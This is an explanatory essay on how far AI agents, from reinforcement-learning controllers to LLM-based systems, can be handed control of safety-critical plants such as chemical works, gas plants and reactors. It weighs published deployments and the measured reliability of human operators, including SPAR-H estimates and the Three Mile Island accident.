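# When can AI be trusted to run safety-critical industrial plant?

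## What does a plant operator do, and what would an AI take over?

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and air traffic systems are safety-critical plant because a loss of control can kill people or cause serious damage. Automatic equipment makes most of the minute-to-minute adjustments. Trained operators, working mainly from a control room, monitor the plant, diagnose problems and decide what to do about them. Software agents can now do parts of that job. Many recent agents run on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it read plant data and send commands. An AI operator is an AI agent that monitors the plant as an operator would and acts on it without a person approving each action.

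Running a plant involves several different jobs, and whether an AI agent deserves trust depends a good deal on which of them it is given.

### A valve that sticks open

Take a steel vessel that holds gas at 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. Gas comes in through one valve and goes out through another. One afternoon the inlet valve sticks wide open. If the temperature stays constant, the pressure $P$ changes at the rate

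$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{RT}{V}\,(F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{out}}),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $V$ the volume of the vessel, $R$ the gas constant and $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ the flows in and out. The pressure climbs for as long as more gas comes in than goes out.

Basic process control, the automatic loops that hold temperature, pressure, level and flow at set values, responds before any person does. The pressure loop compares the measured pressure with 10 bar and opens the outlet valve further. If the outlet can pass the extra gas, the pressure settles back at 10 bar, and it is easy to miss that the valve is now, say, 90% open instead of the usual 60%. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant for testing LLM agents. Their monitoring software tracks the controllers' outputs as well as the measurements, because an unusual output can reveal a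 fault that doesn't show in the pressure reading. If the outlet can't pass the extra gas, the valve opens fully and the loop can do no more to limit the pressure.

An alarm sounds at 11 bar. Engineers set alarm limits below the shutdown limits to give the operator some warning, but neither the alarm nor acknowledging it changes anything in the vessel. If the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a minute and automatic shutdown comes at 12 bar, the operator has ten minutes to work out why it is rising and find a response that works. The inlet valve has stuck, so the obvious command, to close it, does nothing. Slowing the compressor that feeds the vessel might work, as might sending a colleague to shut a hand valve upstream or opening a second outlet for the gas.

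The safety shutdown system acts at 12 bar. This is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. The term in standards is "safety instrumented system", and an event that requires it to act is called a "demand". It has its own pressure sensor and closes its own shut-off valve in the feed line. It needs a separate valve because even a correct command has no effect if the valve receiving it has failed. In the OperAItor simulation, every command goes through four stages: the control loop's request, any change by the operator or agent, any override by the safety system, and finally what the equipment can physically deliver.

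If the shut-off valve also fails, the pressure opens a relief valve at, say, 13 bar, and the gas escapes to a flare or some other safe place. The relief valve is typically spring-loaded and contains no software.

All of this assumes that the layers are in service. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident that did tens of millions of dollars of damage at a plant with several such layers. The pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock (an automatic trip) was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. The process material tended to solidify if it stopped moving, and the site had got into the habit of bypassing safeguards to keep production going. People in a plant can therefore remove layers as well as act as one. A company that gives an AI operator their authority has to decide whether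 that includes bypassing safeguards. Vyas and Mercangöz ruled this out for their agents, which cannot change a trip limit or override the protective logic.

In *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, Dowell (2018) counts the operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer in its own right and argues that any estimate of how often a layer fails must cover everything inside it. For the vessel, that would mean the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the compressor control they use. Replacing the operator with an AI changes one of these parts, and the layer can still fail because of a bad sensor.

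### The rest of the shift

In normal running, control room operators coordinate the automatic control loops, watch the auxiliary units, handle disturbances and keep the plant on its production targets (Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*). Operators also tour the site, take samples, clean equipment and look for problems visible only from outside the vessels. Software would need a robot or a camera to do any of this outdoor work.

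Start-up and shutdown are harder. Engineers tune the automatic loops for the plant's usual conditions, which don't hold during start-up. The vessel begins empty, so its low-pressure alarm is on although nothing is wrong, and the operator has to let gas in gradually and switch each loop to automatic at the right moment. Alhazmi, a researcher at the chemical company SABIC, writes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) that process-safety incidents concentrate in these transitions. Still, a start-up is planned, so engineers can write down much of the sequence beforehand.

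The remaining events are faults that the written procedures don't cover. They are the hardest to automate because the cause can be unclear. High pressure in the vessel, for example, could come from a stuck inlet valve, a blocked outlet, too much heat, or a sensor that reads high when the true pressure is fine. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that one symptom can have several causes that need different responses, and that operators' written instructions rarely capture this.

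A sensor that reads low is worse. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate one that reads 1.2 bar below the true pressure, on a reactor that normally runs at 3.0 bar. The control loop compares the false reading with 3.0 bar and closes the vent. The sensor would read 3.0 bar only once the true pressure reached 4.2 bar, which is above the 4.0 bar at which the first pressure interlock acts. Meanwhile, the display shows a pressure at or below normal.

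An engineer could write a rule for any one of these cases, but there are a great many of them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of operators' responses to alarms, says that plants do not usually automate recovery from an alarm because the causes vary so widely. Borghesan and colleagues consider expert systems with fixed logic too rigid for the range of possible upsets. Alhazmi adds that holding a pressure steady reduces to a feedback law, which engineers can prove things about, whereas handling an abnormal situation takes a series of diagnoses and decisions based on measurements that may be incomplete or contradict one another.

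Shutting down a chemical plant loses production and carries its own risk, because incidents concentrate in this kind of transition. A driverless metro train, by contrast, can stop safely and wait.

Any automatic decision-maker would need simulations of abnormal operation for its training and testing, but Borghesan and colleagues judged the common simulation packages very limited at producing them. Newer research simulators do better, and the one in OperAItor has 18 fault mechanisms. But a simulator contains only the faults its builders thought of, so a good score on it is weak evidence that an AI can handle others.

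### Four functions, and four degrees of handover

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different extent: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the vessel, these are collecting the pressures, flows and valve positions, concluding that the inlet valve has stuck and the sensor is fine, choosing to slow the compressor rather than use the hand valve, and sending the command. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, divides the work of a nuclear control room in nearly the same way, into detection, diagnosis, action planning and action.

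Instruments and remote controls took over much of the gathering and carrying out long ago. The new agents matter because they can also analyse and choose. How much control they then have depends on what stands between the choice and the plant:

| Degree | What the AI does about the stuck valve | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reports a probable stuck valve and suggests slowing the compressor | Decides, and sends the command |
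| Action with approval | Prepares the command to slow the compressor | Approves or rejects it; nothing happens until then |
| Action under supervision | Slows the compressor | Watches, and can interrupt |
| Action without supervision | Slows the compressor and deals with whatever follows | Does not watch in real time; may read the log later |

Handover, the transfer of control from people to an AI operator, happens when the AI no longer needs a person's approval to act and is only supervised. If the person stops paying attention while approval is still required, the AI can't adjust the compressor, and the danger is delay. Under supervision, the AI acts anyway, and nobody corrects it if it is wrong.

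Descriptions of these systems can obscure who makes the decisions. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write that the LLM in their design "never holds execution authority", since a validator checks every proposal before it reaches the plant. The validator is software, either a set of logical checks or a simulation of the proposed action. It may well be a good idea, but if the proposals it accepts need no human approval, the AI is operating the plant within the limits the validator enforces.

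A plant can give an AI different degrees of autonomy in different kinds of work. Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues note in *The autonomous industrial plant* (2020) that control room work, field work and maintenance, and production planning may each need their own level. The level can also vary with operating conditions. An agent might act under supervision during normal running but only give advice during start-up.

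The division into four functions is rough. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* reports that even experts can have difficulty telling the types and levels of automation apart. Automating the action can also give people a new task, supervising it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This is a serious objection to using the four functions to predict how well people will perform beside an AI, but it matters less if the aim is only to state precisely what a plant has handed over.

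### How each kind of controller arrives at an action

Two systems with the same authority can reach their actions in very different ways, which affects what engineers can test.

A conventional controller calculates. The pressure loop on the vessel would typically use a proportional-integral law,

$$u=b+K_p\left(e+\frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt\right),$$

where $u$ is the opening of the outlet valve, $b$ its usual opening, $e$ the amount by which the pressure exceeds 10 bar, and $K_p$ and $T_i$ constants that an engineer tunes. The first term in the bracket responds to the present error and the integral to the error that has built up so far. Anyone with the formula and the pressure record can work out what the valve will do.

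A reinforcement-learning controller is trained rather than written as a formula. A training program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, scores the results with a reward and adjusts a neural network so that actions with good results become more likely. The finished network turns readings into an action, even in situations that never came up in training, where there is no particular reason to expect a good one. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on LLM agents for handling faults, says such controllers have optimised reactor operation and crystallisation but need extensive training, simulation and validation before they go into a plant. Bye mentions a machine-learning controller that holds the level in a chemical tank where a conventional one would be inadequate. He thinks engineers can test a controller like this for its intended use if they restrict its inputs and outputs. He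 also thinks they can show, to a certain extent, that such algorithms give the same output for the same input.

A rule-based agent looks up its action in a set of rules. One rule for the vessel might be to slow the compressor if the pressure is above 11 bar and the outlet valve is fully open. An optimising agent instead uses a model of the plant to predict the results of several possible moves, then picks the one that scores best on a stated objective. Industry already uses this method, called model predictive control. As Alhazmi notes, it keeps the plant within its limits only while the model is valid. If the inlet valve is stuck but the model assumes it still moves, the agent will produce a plan that relies on moving it.

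An LLM agent writes a proposal from text and data. In OperAItor, statistical monitoring of 42 signals first detects abnormal behaviour. Other modules list possible faults, look up the connected equipment and its constraints, and prepare a brief. The LLM then proposes a plan in a fixed format. Software checks that the plant can carry out the plan, and in most configurations a validator judges whether the plan is appropriate. A rejected plan can go back to the LLM for revision. An LLM is attractive because it can use procedures and descriptions that nobody has turned into rules. However, it samples its answer from a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Vyas and colleagues also warn that it may invent a component name or ignore a valve's limits.

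It is also slow compared with a control loop. Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock while their agents worked. Alhazmi allowed three minutes for each decision, which would take nearly a third of the operator's ten minutes at the vessel. This is one reason designers put LLM agents above the ordinary loops, where the agents change set values or start a standby pump while conventional control continuously adjusts the valves.

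In 15 of Alhazmi's simulated runs where basic control alone ended in a trip, an LLM agent and a fixed rule table both kept the plant within its limits. The LLM identified the cause in all 15 runs, but the rule table did so in only 2. A correct diagnosis was therefore not necessary to keep the plant within its limits, apparently because the remedies were already built into the plant and only needed switching on. Diagnosis should matter much more for a fault with no prepared remedy, but the test included no such faults. It also did not compare the agents with human operators.

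Asking which functions a plant can hand over to AI, in which conditions and on what evidence, is more useful than asking whether AI can run a plant, because some functions can be tested more fully than others. A reinforcement-learning controller that holds the vessel at 10 bar in normal running, with a working shutdown system behind it, has a narrow task that engineers can test across its whole range. But nobody can list in advance all the situations in which an LLM agent might have ten minutes to decide between slowing the compressor and shutting down the plant.

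## How much control have plants given to AI so far?

Some plants already let AI move valves without anyone approving each move. The best-documented cases each involve a single process unit, with operators watching and the existing safety equipment still in place. Many other products only advise operators. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell or use these systems, and most are about savings.

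### Two valves on a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant supplies part of the column's heat, and steam, which costs money, supplies the rest. Two valves control the waste heat. A bad setting upsets the liquid level in the column, which can spoil the product, and sudden rain or snow can make a good setting bad. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports that the plant had tried model predictive control and rule-based automation without success, so operators adjusted the valves by hand.

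Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system company where Chai works, and JSR, which then owned the plant, used a reinforcement-learning controller for the job. It runs Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned on a simulator engineers had built from the plant's design data and, by Chai's account, needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles.

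Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, told Yokogawa (2023) that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward. A very simple reward for a column like this one (an illustration, not Yokogawa's formula) would be

$$r=-\left(\alpha\,|L-L_{\text{set}}|+\beta\,S\right),$$

where $L$ is the liquid level, $L_{\text{set}}$ its target, $S$ the steam used, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weights that the engineers choose. With a larger $\beta$, the controller learns to save more steam and tolerate a less steady level. Anything the engineers leave out of the reward, such as wear on the valves, has no influence on what it learns.

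The companies gave the AI control of the plant's valves in steps. Engineers first compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong, then ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's account of the project with interviews of plant staff, reports that operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves during the live-data stage. The companies connected the AI to the valves only after that. It controlled them for 35 consecutive days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with operators monitoring. The existing interlocks stayed in service, the companies had a plan for an AI malfunction, and staff could stop the AI and return to ordinary control.

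Yokogawa distinguishes this arrangement from two that give the AI less control, in which it suggests set values to an operator or enters them into existing control loops. At Yokkaichi the AI controls the two valves without a conventional loop in between, so a bad decision affects the column directly. But its task is narrow. It has to keep the level within 5% of its target while making the most of the waste heat, which was one laborious part of the operators' job. It doesn't diagnose failed pumps or decide whether to shut down the unit.

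During the 35 days, operators phoned one member of staff several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now regard these moves as a source of know-how, and they say the operators have become comfortable with the system. The calls are still a little worrying, because the operators could stop the AI but apparently weren't sure whether they should. An operator who can't tell a clever move from a mistake will have trouble knowing when to step in.

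ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of testing. The companies reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and ran stably through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. By July 2026 Chai was reporting three years of full operation.

Yokogawa's accounts of what happened to the software in that time are not entirely consistent. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and Chai also claims in the slides that no model change or tuning was necessary. But according to the interviews, a new and more stable version went into service in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. Perhaps the old version could have kept running and the engineers improved it anyway. The discrepancy matters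 because one version's record is weaker evidence about its successor.

Three years of AI control is a respectable record for one column. The companies say they saw no problems during the year-long test, and a member of the plant's staff puts the AI's reliability at 100%. None of these accounts includes a count of how often staff switched the AI off or how often a safety shutdown system had to act. Yokogawa also says the AI improves safety because fewer manual inputs mean fewer human errors. That is plausible, but the company gives no measurements of this benefit.

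### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger application of FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Several coordinated agents control the unit that removes acid gases, chiefly carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from raw natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb the acid gases. Steam then heats the solution to drive them off, and the amine is reused. Using more amine and steam makes the gas cleaner but costs more.

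Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, giving them more sections of the unit until they controlled its core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* instead lists the phases as simulation, gradual rollout across the unit and integration with the control system.

The agents work through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's production control system, which the company says it used to draw on the plant's existing safety functions. The trade magazine Engineer Live is more explicit, reporting that the interlocks remained "fully intact", but that assurance doesn't come from Yokogawa or Aramco. If it is right, the agents can adjust the process within its limits but can't change the point at which the protective equipment acts.

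Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that the process is more stable. It calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is still under way. In the announcement, an Aramco senior vice president talks about efficiency and value but gives no figures.

These are measures of efficiency, and a plant that uses less steam could be either safer or less safe. If the agents save steam by holding conditions steadier, the unit probably spends less time near its limits. They could also save it by cleaning the gas only just enough, which would leave less margin when the incoming gas changes. Comparing the number of trips, demands on the safety shutdown system and batches of off-specification gas before and after the handover would help to show which is happening. Yokogawa also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention,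 so operators still intervene sometimes. One could probably learn more about the agents from a list of those occasions than from the savings.

Yokogawa defines this type of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live's retelling goes further and credits it with the robustness that mission-critical energy applications require. The savings at Fadhili can't be used to determine how far the ability extends, because they are averages that a serious hour-long upset would barely change.

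### Agents that respond to abnormal situations

FKDPP adjusts valves in a process that is running more or less normally. Honeywell, an American control-system maker, is trying to automate the operator's response to abnormal situations. In June 2026 it introduced Experion Cognition, a platform whose agents detect these situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them (Honeywell, 2026). It demonstrated the platform in a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of the year.

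As described, Borouge's project is the most ambitious of the process-plant projects, because it would hand over both diagnosis and the choice of response. It's hard to tell how much Borouge has handed over so far. Honeywell says the platform makes both recommendations and automated decisions, but its announcement doesn't specify which actions need an operator's approval. The description would fit an agent that silences a nuisance alarm as well as one that cuts the feed to a reactor. The announcement also gives no measured results from Ruwais, only the "potential" for better efficiency and reliability.

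Honeywell and Borouge call the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. In slides for Yokogawa, Chai also lists an AI-driven control room at Ruwais as an industry first.

### Systems that only advise

Honeywell's other control room product, Experion Operations Assistant, has a more modest role. Honeywell launched it commercially in March 2026 as "decision support" (Honeywell, 2026). It uses language models to analyse a plant's past data and live readings, and warns operators of trouble ahead. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the ordinary alarm would have sounded.

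For the gas vessel with the stuck inlet valve, a forecast 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would give the operator 15 or 20 minutes instead of ten, perhaps long enough for a colleague to walk to the hand valve. The operator would still have to work out the cause and choose the response.

TotalEnergies tested the assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that, in preliminary results, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead. Five events is a small sample, and the average doesn't show whether any warning came too late to use. The article also gives no figures for missed events or false warnings. Frequent false warnings could make the operators' work harder even if the assistant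 forecast all five events.

AI that only advises operators can also save energy. Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI models to recommend operating conditions at its plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The models draw on more than a million simulations that engineers ran in advance, so a recommendation takes seconds. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024.

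That is less than the 40% saving at Yokkaichi, but the plants differ too much to attribute the gap to AI control. Some of the saving is clearly possible without handing over control, so a company that wants to give an AI control to save steam should first find out how much it would save if operators followed the AI's advice.

### Running a platform from the shore

Aker BP is building three platforms at Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, and plans to start production in 2027. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty for periods, so Yggdrasil can sound like an autonomous plant. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, describes the project in POWER, a trade magazine.

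The staff are moving to a control room in Stavanger and will make decisions from there. Koch describes AI that will flag anomalies, rank the actions to take and draw up shift plans, while human operators keep final authority. He is wary of systems that give a slightly different answer each time, which he thinks is acceptable in drafting a report but not in a process plant. The language models behind many recent agents vary their answers in this way.

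Aker BP eventually wants to start up the platforms at the press of one button. Pumps, compressors and wells have to come on in a precise order, and Koch reckons that a single misstep can lose up to a week of production or mean sending technicians out by helicopter. A fixed program could handle much of this sequence. AI would add more when something unexpected happens, such as a change in a well's pressure since the last start. Koch calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

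Distance does strengthen the case for handing control to AI, though. An operator in Stavanger can't walk over to a pump and listen to it, and if the link to shore fails, equipment on the platform has to keep the process safe by itself. Separate shutdown equipment can do that by stopping production, but a company that wanted the platform to keep producing would have to leave more decisions to the equipment on board.

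### Nuclear power

The most ambitious published figure for AI control comes from the US government. On December 3, 2025, Rian Bahran, the Department of Energy's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Reactors, spoke at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that he showed a slide with an estimate of less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations" for future AI-controlled plants.

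It is unclear whether the five percent is a share of operating hours, decisions or individual adjustments, and a power station would run very differently in each case. The slide also goes further than what Bahran said about operations in the talk, where he described digital twins, simulations kept close to the real plant, that would interpret its data, detect small deviations early and recommend preemptive actions. A reactor could use such a system while its operators still made all the decisions they make now. The estimate describes an aim, and the regulator decides whether a particular reactor may run that way.

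Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called the claims "quite concerning". The department also plans to use AI to help produce safety analyses and licensing documents. Khlaaf argued that this plan and the aspiration together amount to a concerted effort to move away from having people in the loop. She called this unheard of in other safety-critical systems, where frameworks typically emphasise meaningful human control.

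Khlaaf's objection is stronger for a whole reactor than for its parts. At Yokkaichi an AI has run two valves for years, and Yokogawa reported that the 35-day trial needed "basically, no human intervention", so there is a precedent for low intervention in normal running. But the operators there watch the column, can stop the AI, and still know how to run the valves by hand because they used to do it every day. People can keep meaningful control in an arrangement like that, but it would be much harder at a power station where they had rarely made a decision for ten years. Using AI both to analyse safety and to run the plant, as Khlaaf describes, is also worse than doing either alone, because people who rely on AI for the safety analysis are less able to check the AI that runs the plant independently.

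Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who was in the audience, worried that small mistakes by AI systems could cascade into a serious accident, and that people could lose the know-how and safety culture they need to respond. The second worry applies even if the AI performs perfectly in normal operation. Bahran's estimate covers only normal operation, so even a low figure leaves open who would handle an accident and how much practice they would have had.

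### Why firms want handover, and what they hold back

Money is the most obvious reason to give AI control. When Honeywell Technologies launched an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria in October 2026, it estimated that the platform could bring in more than $60 million a year at full capacity. The estimate excludes installation costs, and the company doesn't guarantee it. The platform mainly finds bottlenecks and recommends actions, so much of the estimated gain may not depend on giving the AI control. The case for direct control is stronger where the process needs constant small corrections. Staff at Yokkaichi say that the AI can work both valves at once and a person can't, and an operator who had to approve every movement would be back to doing the old job.

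Companies are also losing experienced staff. Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials said the retirement of people who keep plants safe was one of the pressures behind the Yokkaichi project. Honeywell promises that Experion Cognition will help less experienced operators run a plant with a veteran's knowledge, and expects each operator to take on a wider range of responsibilities. But at Yokkaichi, the approval of veteran operators was one of the tests the AI had to pass before it got control of the valves. A plant that waits until its veterans have gone will have more reason to hand over control but fewer people able to judge whether it should, a problem the announcements don't discuss.

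Companies are fairly consistent about what they keep from AI. The protective equipment stayed outside the AI's control at Yokkaichi and, according to Engineer Live, at Fadhili. People also keep the means to overrule or disconnect the AI. Forge Cognition, another Honeywell Technologies product, is mainly for buildings. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and Honeywell Technologies (2026) says operators can override it at any time. Customers may not use the autonomous mode. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, the company's technology chief says humans will run the system for now.

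Companies have been slowest to let AI decide what to do about unfamiliar faults. The reinforcement-learning controllers control valves directly but have a narrow task, while the products built on language models can consider a much wider range of problems but mostly only give advice, with the possible exception of Experion Cognition at Ruwais. This seems sensible, because the narrow task is easier to test. However, Evonik is developing a way to send its models' results straight to the plant's control systems, which could remove the operator's review of each adjustment.

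## How reliable are human operators?

Companies have mostly left unfamiliar faults to people. That is a good policy if people handle such faults well, but it is hard to say how often they do. Safety engineers can estimate how often an operator will fail, but these estimates are less certain than they look. Accident reports, the other obvious source, leave out most of what operators do well.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

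A human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person fails at a particular task on a given occasion:

$$\text{HEP}=\frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of opportunities to fail}}.$$

If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.003. A plant might see a stuck inlet valve once in ten years, with a different person on shift each time, so there are too few cases to calculate the HEP by counting errors. Human reliability analysis (HRA) instead estimates the HEP from the nature of the task and the conditions.

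SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods for estimating human error rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its manual in 2005. An analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. The base failure rate is 0.01, or one failure in 100, for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including time, stress, complexity, training, procedures and the interface, and each rating has a multiplier that is applied to the base rate.

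In the gas vessel example, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm at 11 bar and the shutdown at 12. Slowing the compressor from the console takes a few seconds, so suppose the operator keeps one minute for that and has nine to diagnose the problem. Suppose also that an average operator would need about fourteen minutes for the diagnosis. Nine minutes is roughly two-thirds of that, which the manual classes as barely adequate time. Stress is high, and all other conditions are ordinary.

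| | Rating | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Time | Barely adequate to diagnose, enough to act | × 10 | × 1 |
| Stress | High | × 2 | × 2 |
| Training | Ordinary | × 1 | × 1 |
| Interface | Ordinary | × 1 | × 1 |
| Result | | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The two parts add up to about 0.2, so roughly one time in five the operator would not find and carry out a response before the safety shutdown system had to act.

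A second analyst might estimate that an average operator needs only eight minutes. The time multiplier would then drop to 1 and the total to 0.022, or about one failure in 45. The two estimates for the same plant and operator differ ninefold because the analysts disagree about how long the operator needs to think.

Now suppose the display doesn't show the position of the inlet valve. The first analyst would rate the interface as poor for diagnosis, with a multiplier of 10, and get 2.0, which isn't a probability. For cases with three or more conditions worse than normal, the manual gives a correction:

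$$\text{HEP}=\frac{p_0M}{p_0(M-1)+1},$$

where $p_0$ is the base rate and $M$ the product of the multipliers. With $p_0=0.01$ and $M=200$, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 0.67. Fixing the display would take the operator from failing two times in three to failing one time in five. Comparisons like this are probably the best use of the method, since they can point to a repair worth making even if the absolute numbers are off.

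The numbers may well be inaccurate. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, consider SPAR-H reliable and easy to use, but they point out that its documents don't explain clearly where the multipliers come from. They traced most of the multipliers to THERP, an older method whose values are based partly on expert judgement. The NRC has since released a new method, IDHEAS-ECA, and paid PNNL, a US government research laboratory, to examine the technical basis for the form of its calculation.

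### Checking the estimates against real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study compared estimates of this kind with the performance of real nuclear control room crews. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews would do at set tasks in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and independent experts checked the predictions against the results. The NRC lists the tasks as nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam circuit, and four after a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Lois and colleagues, reports that the comparison covered the analysts' descriptions of how crews would behave as well as their probability estimates.

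*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that estimated human error probabilities were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and that the calculated and experimental results were spread over "close to three digits", presumably a factor of nearly 1,000. The paper attributes this partly to the analysts. How deeply they analysed a scenario depended largely on their own knowledge and experience, because the methods gave them too little guidance.

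Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) explain in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that a second study, in the United States, was designed to confirm and extend these findings. The series of papers on the two studies, including *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019), also compares the results of different people applying the same method, which helps to separate the method's faults from differences between those people.

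Simulator tests can't show how reliable operators are either, at least for rare failures. If one crew in ten would fail a task, there is a 28% chance that twelve crews in a row will succeed at it ($0.9^{12}\approx0.28$). Simulator crews also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike operators on a quiet night shift.

The 0.2 for the vessel therefore means roughly that the operator is quite likely to fail, but the figure is very uncertain. If an AI operator failed 5% of the time in tests on the same fault, that would not show it was four times as reliable, because the 5% would be a measurement, while the 0.2 depends heavily on who did the analysis. Testing human operators and the AI on the same faults in the same simulator would be much fairer.

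### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, and part of its core melted. The valve was on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. It had opened correctly when the pressure rose but then failed to close. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close.

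Water escaped for about two hours and twenty-two minutes, according to BTW Media, before the operators shut a second valve downstream. Meanwhile, they made things worse by cutting back the emergency water supply, because the water level in the pressurizer was rising and their training had stressed that it must never fill completely. But the system now held a mixture of steam and water, so a high level in the pressurizer didn't mean the reactor had enough water. A hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure all pointed to a leak, but no instrument combined these signs for the operators.

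The President's Commission named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It listed reasons for that action, including deficient training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It blamed the utility, the equipment suppliers and the regulator for these problems. Given these problems, it thought such an accident was "eventually inevitable". A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Many instruments were out of calibration, and a hanging tag covered one of the lights for the emergency feedwater valves.

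*Physics Today* reported that the commission concluded the main cause was "people-related problems and not equipment problems". Those people include not just the shift crew but also whoever approved an indicator light that showed only what the equipment had been commanded to do, while appearing to show what it had actually done.

SPAR-H, a later method, multiplies the probability of error by 50 for a missing or misleading indication such as this light, by 10 for low training and by 2 for high stress. With the correction, these give a 0.91 chance of a failed diagnosis. But rating the light as misleading relies on hindsight. An analyst who took it at face value before the accident would have rated the interface as ordinary and calculated a 0.2 chance.

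At Three Mile Island in 1979, an indicator light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. An AI operator would have had the same instruments, and would have needed to distrust the light because a pipe was hot and a sump was filling. Perhaps a good one would have, since it could check every reading at once.

### "Caused by human error"

Claims that people cause most accidents usually come from counts of accidents in which investigators found a human error. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, put the share at up to 80% for aviation. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing aviation safety through in-time safety management*, write that such statistics led to more automation. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of Uber, which was planning an air taxi service. It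 noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that moving to full autonomy as quickly as possible would make the service safest.

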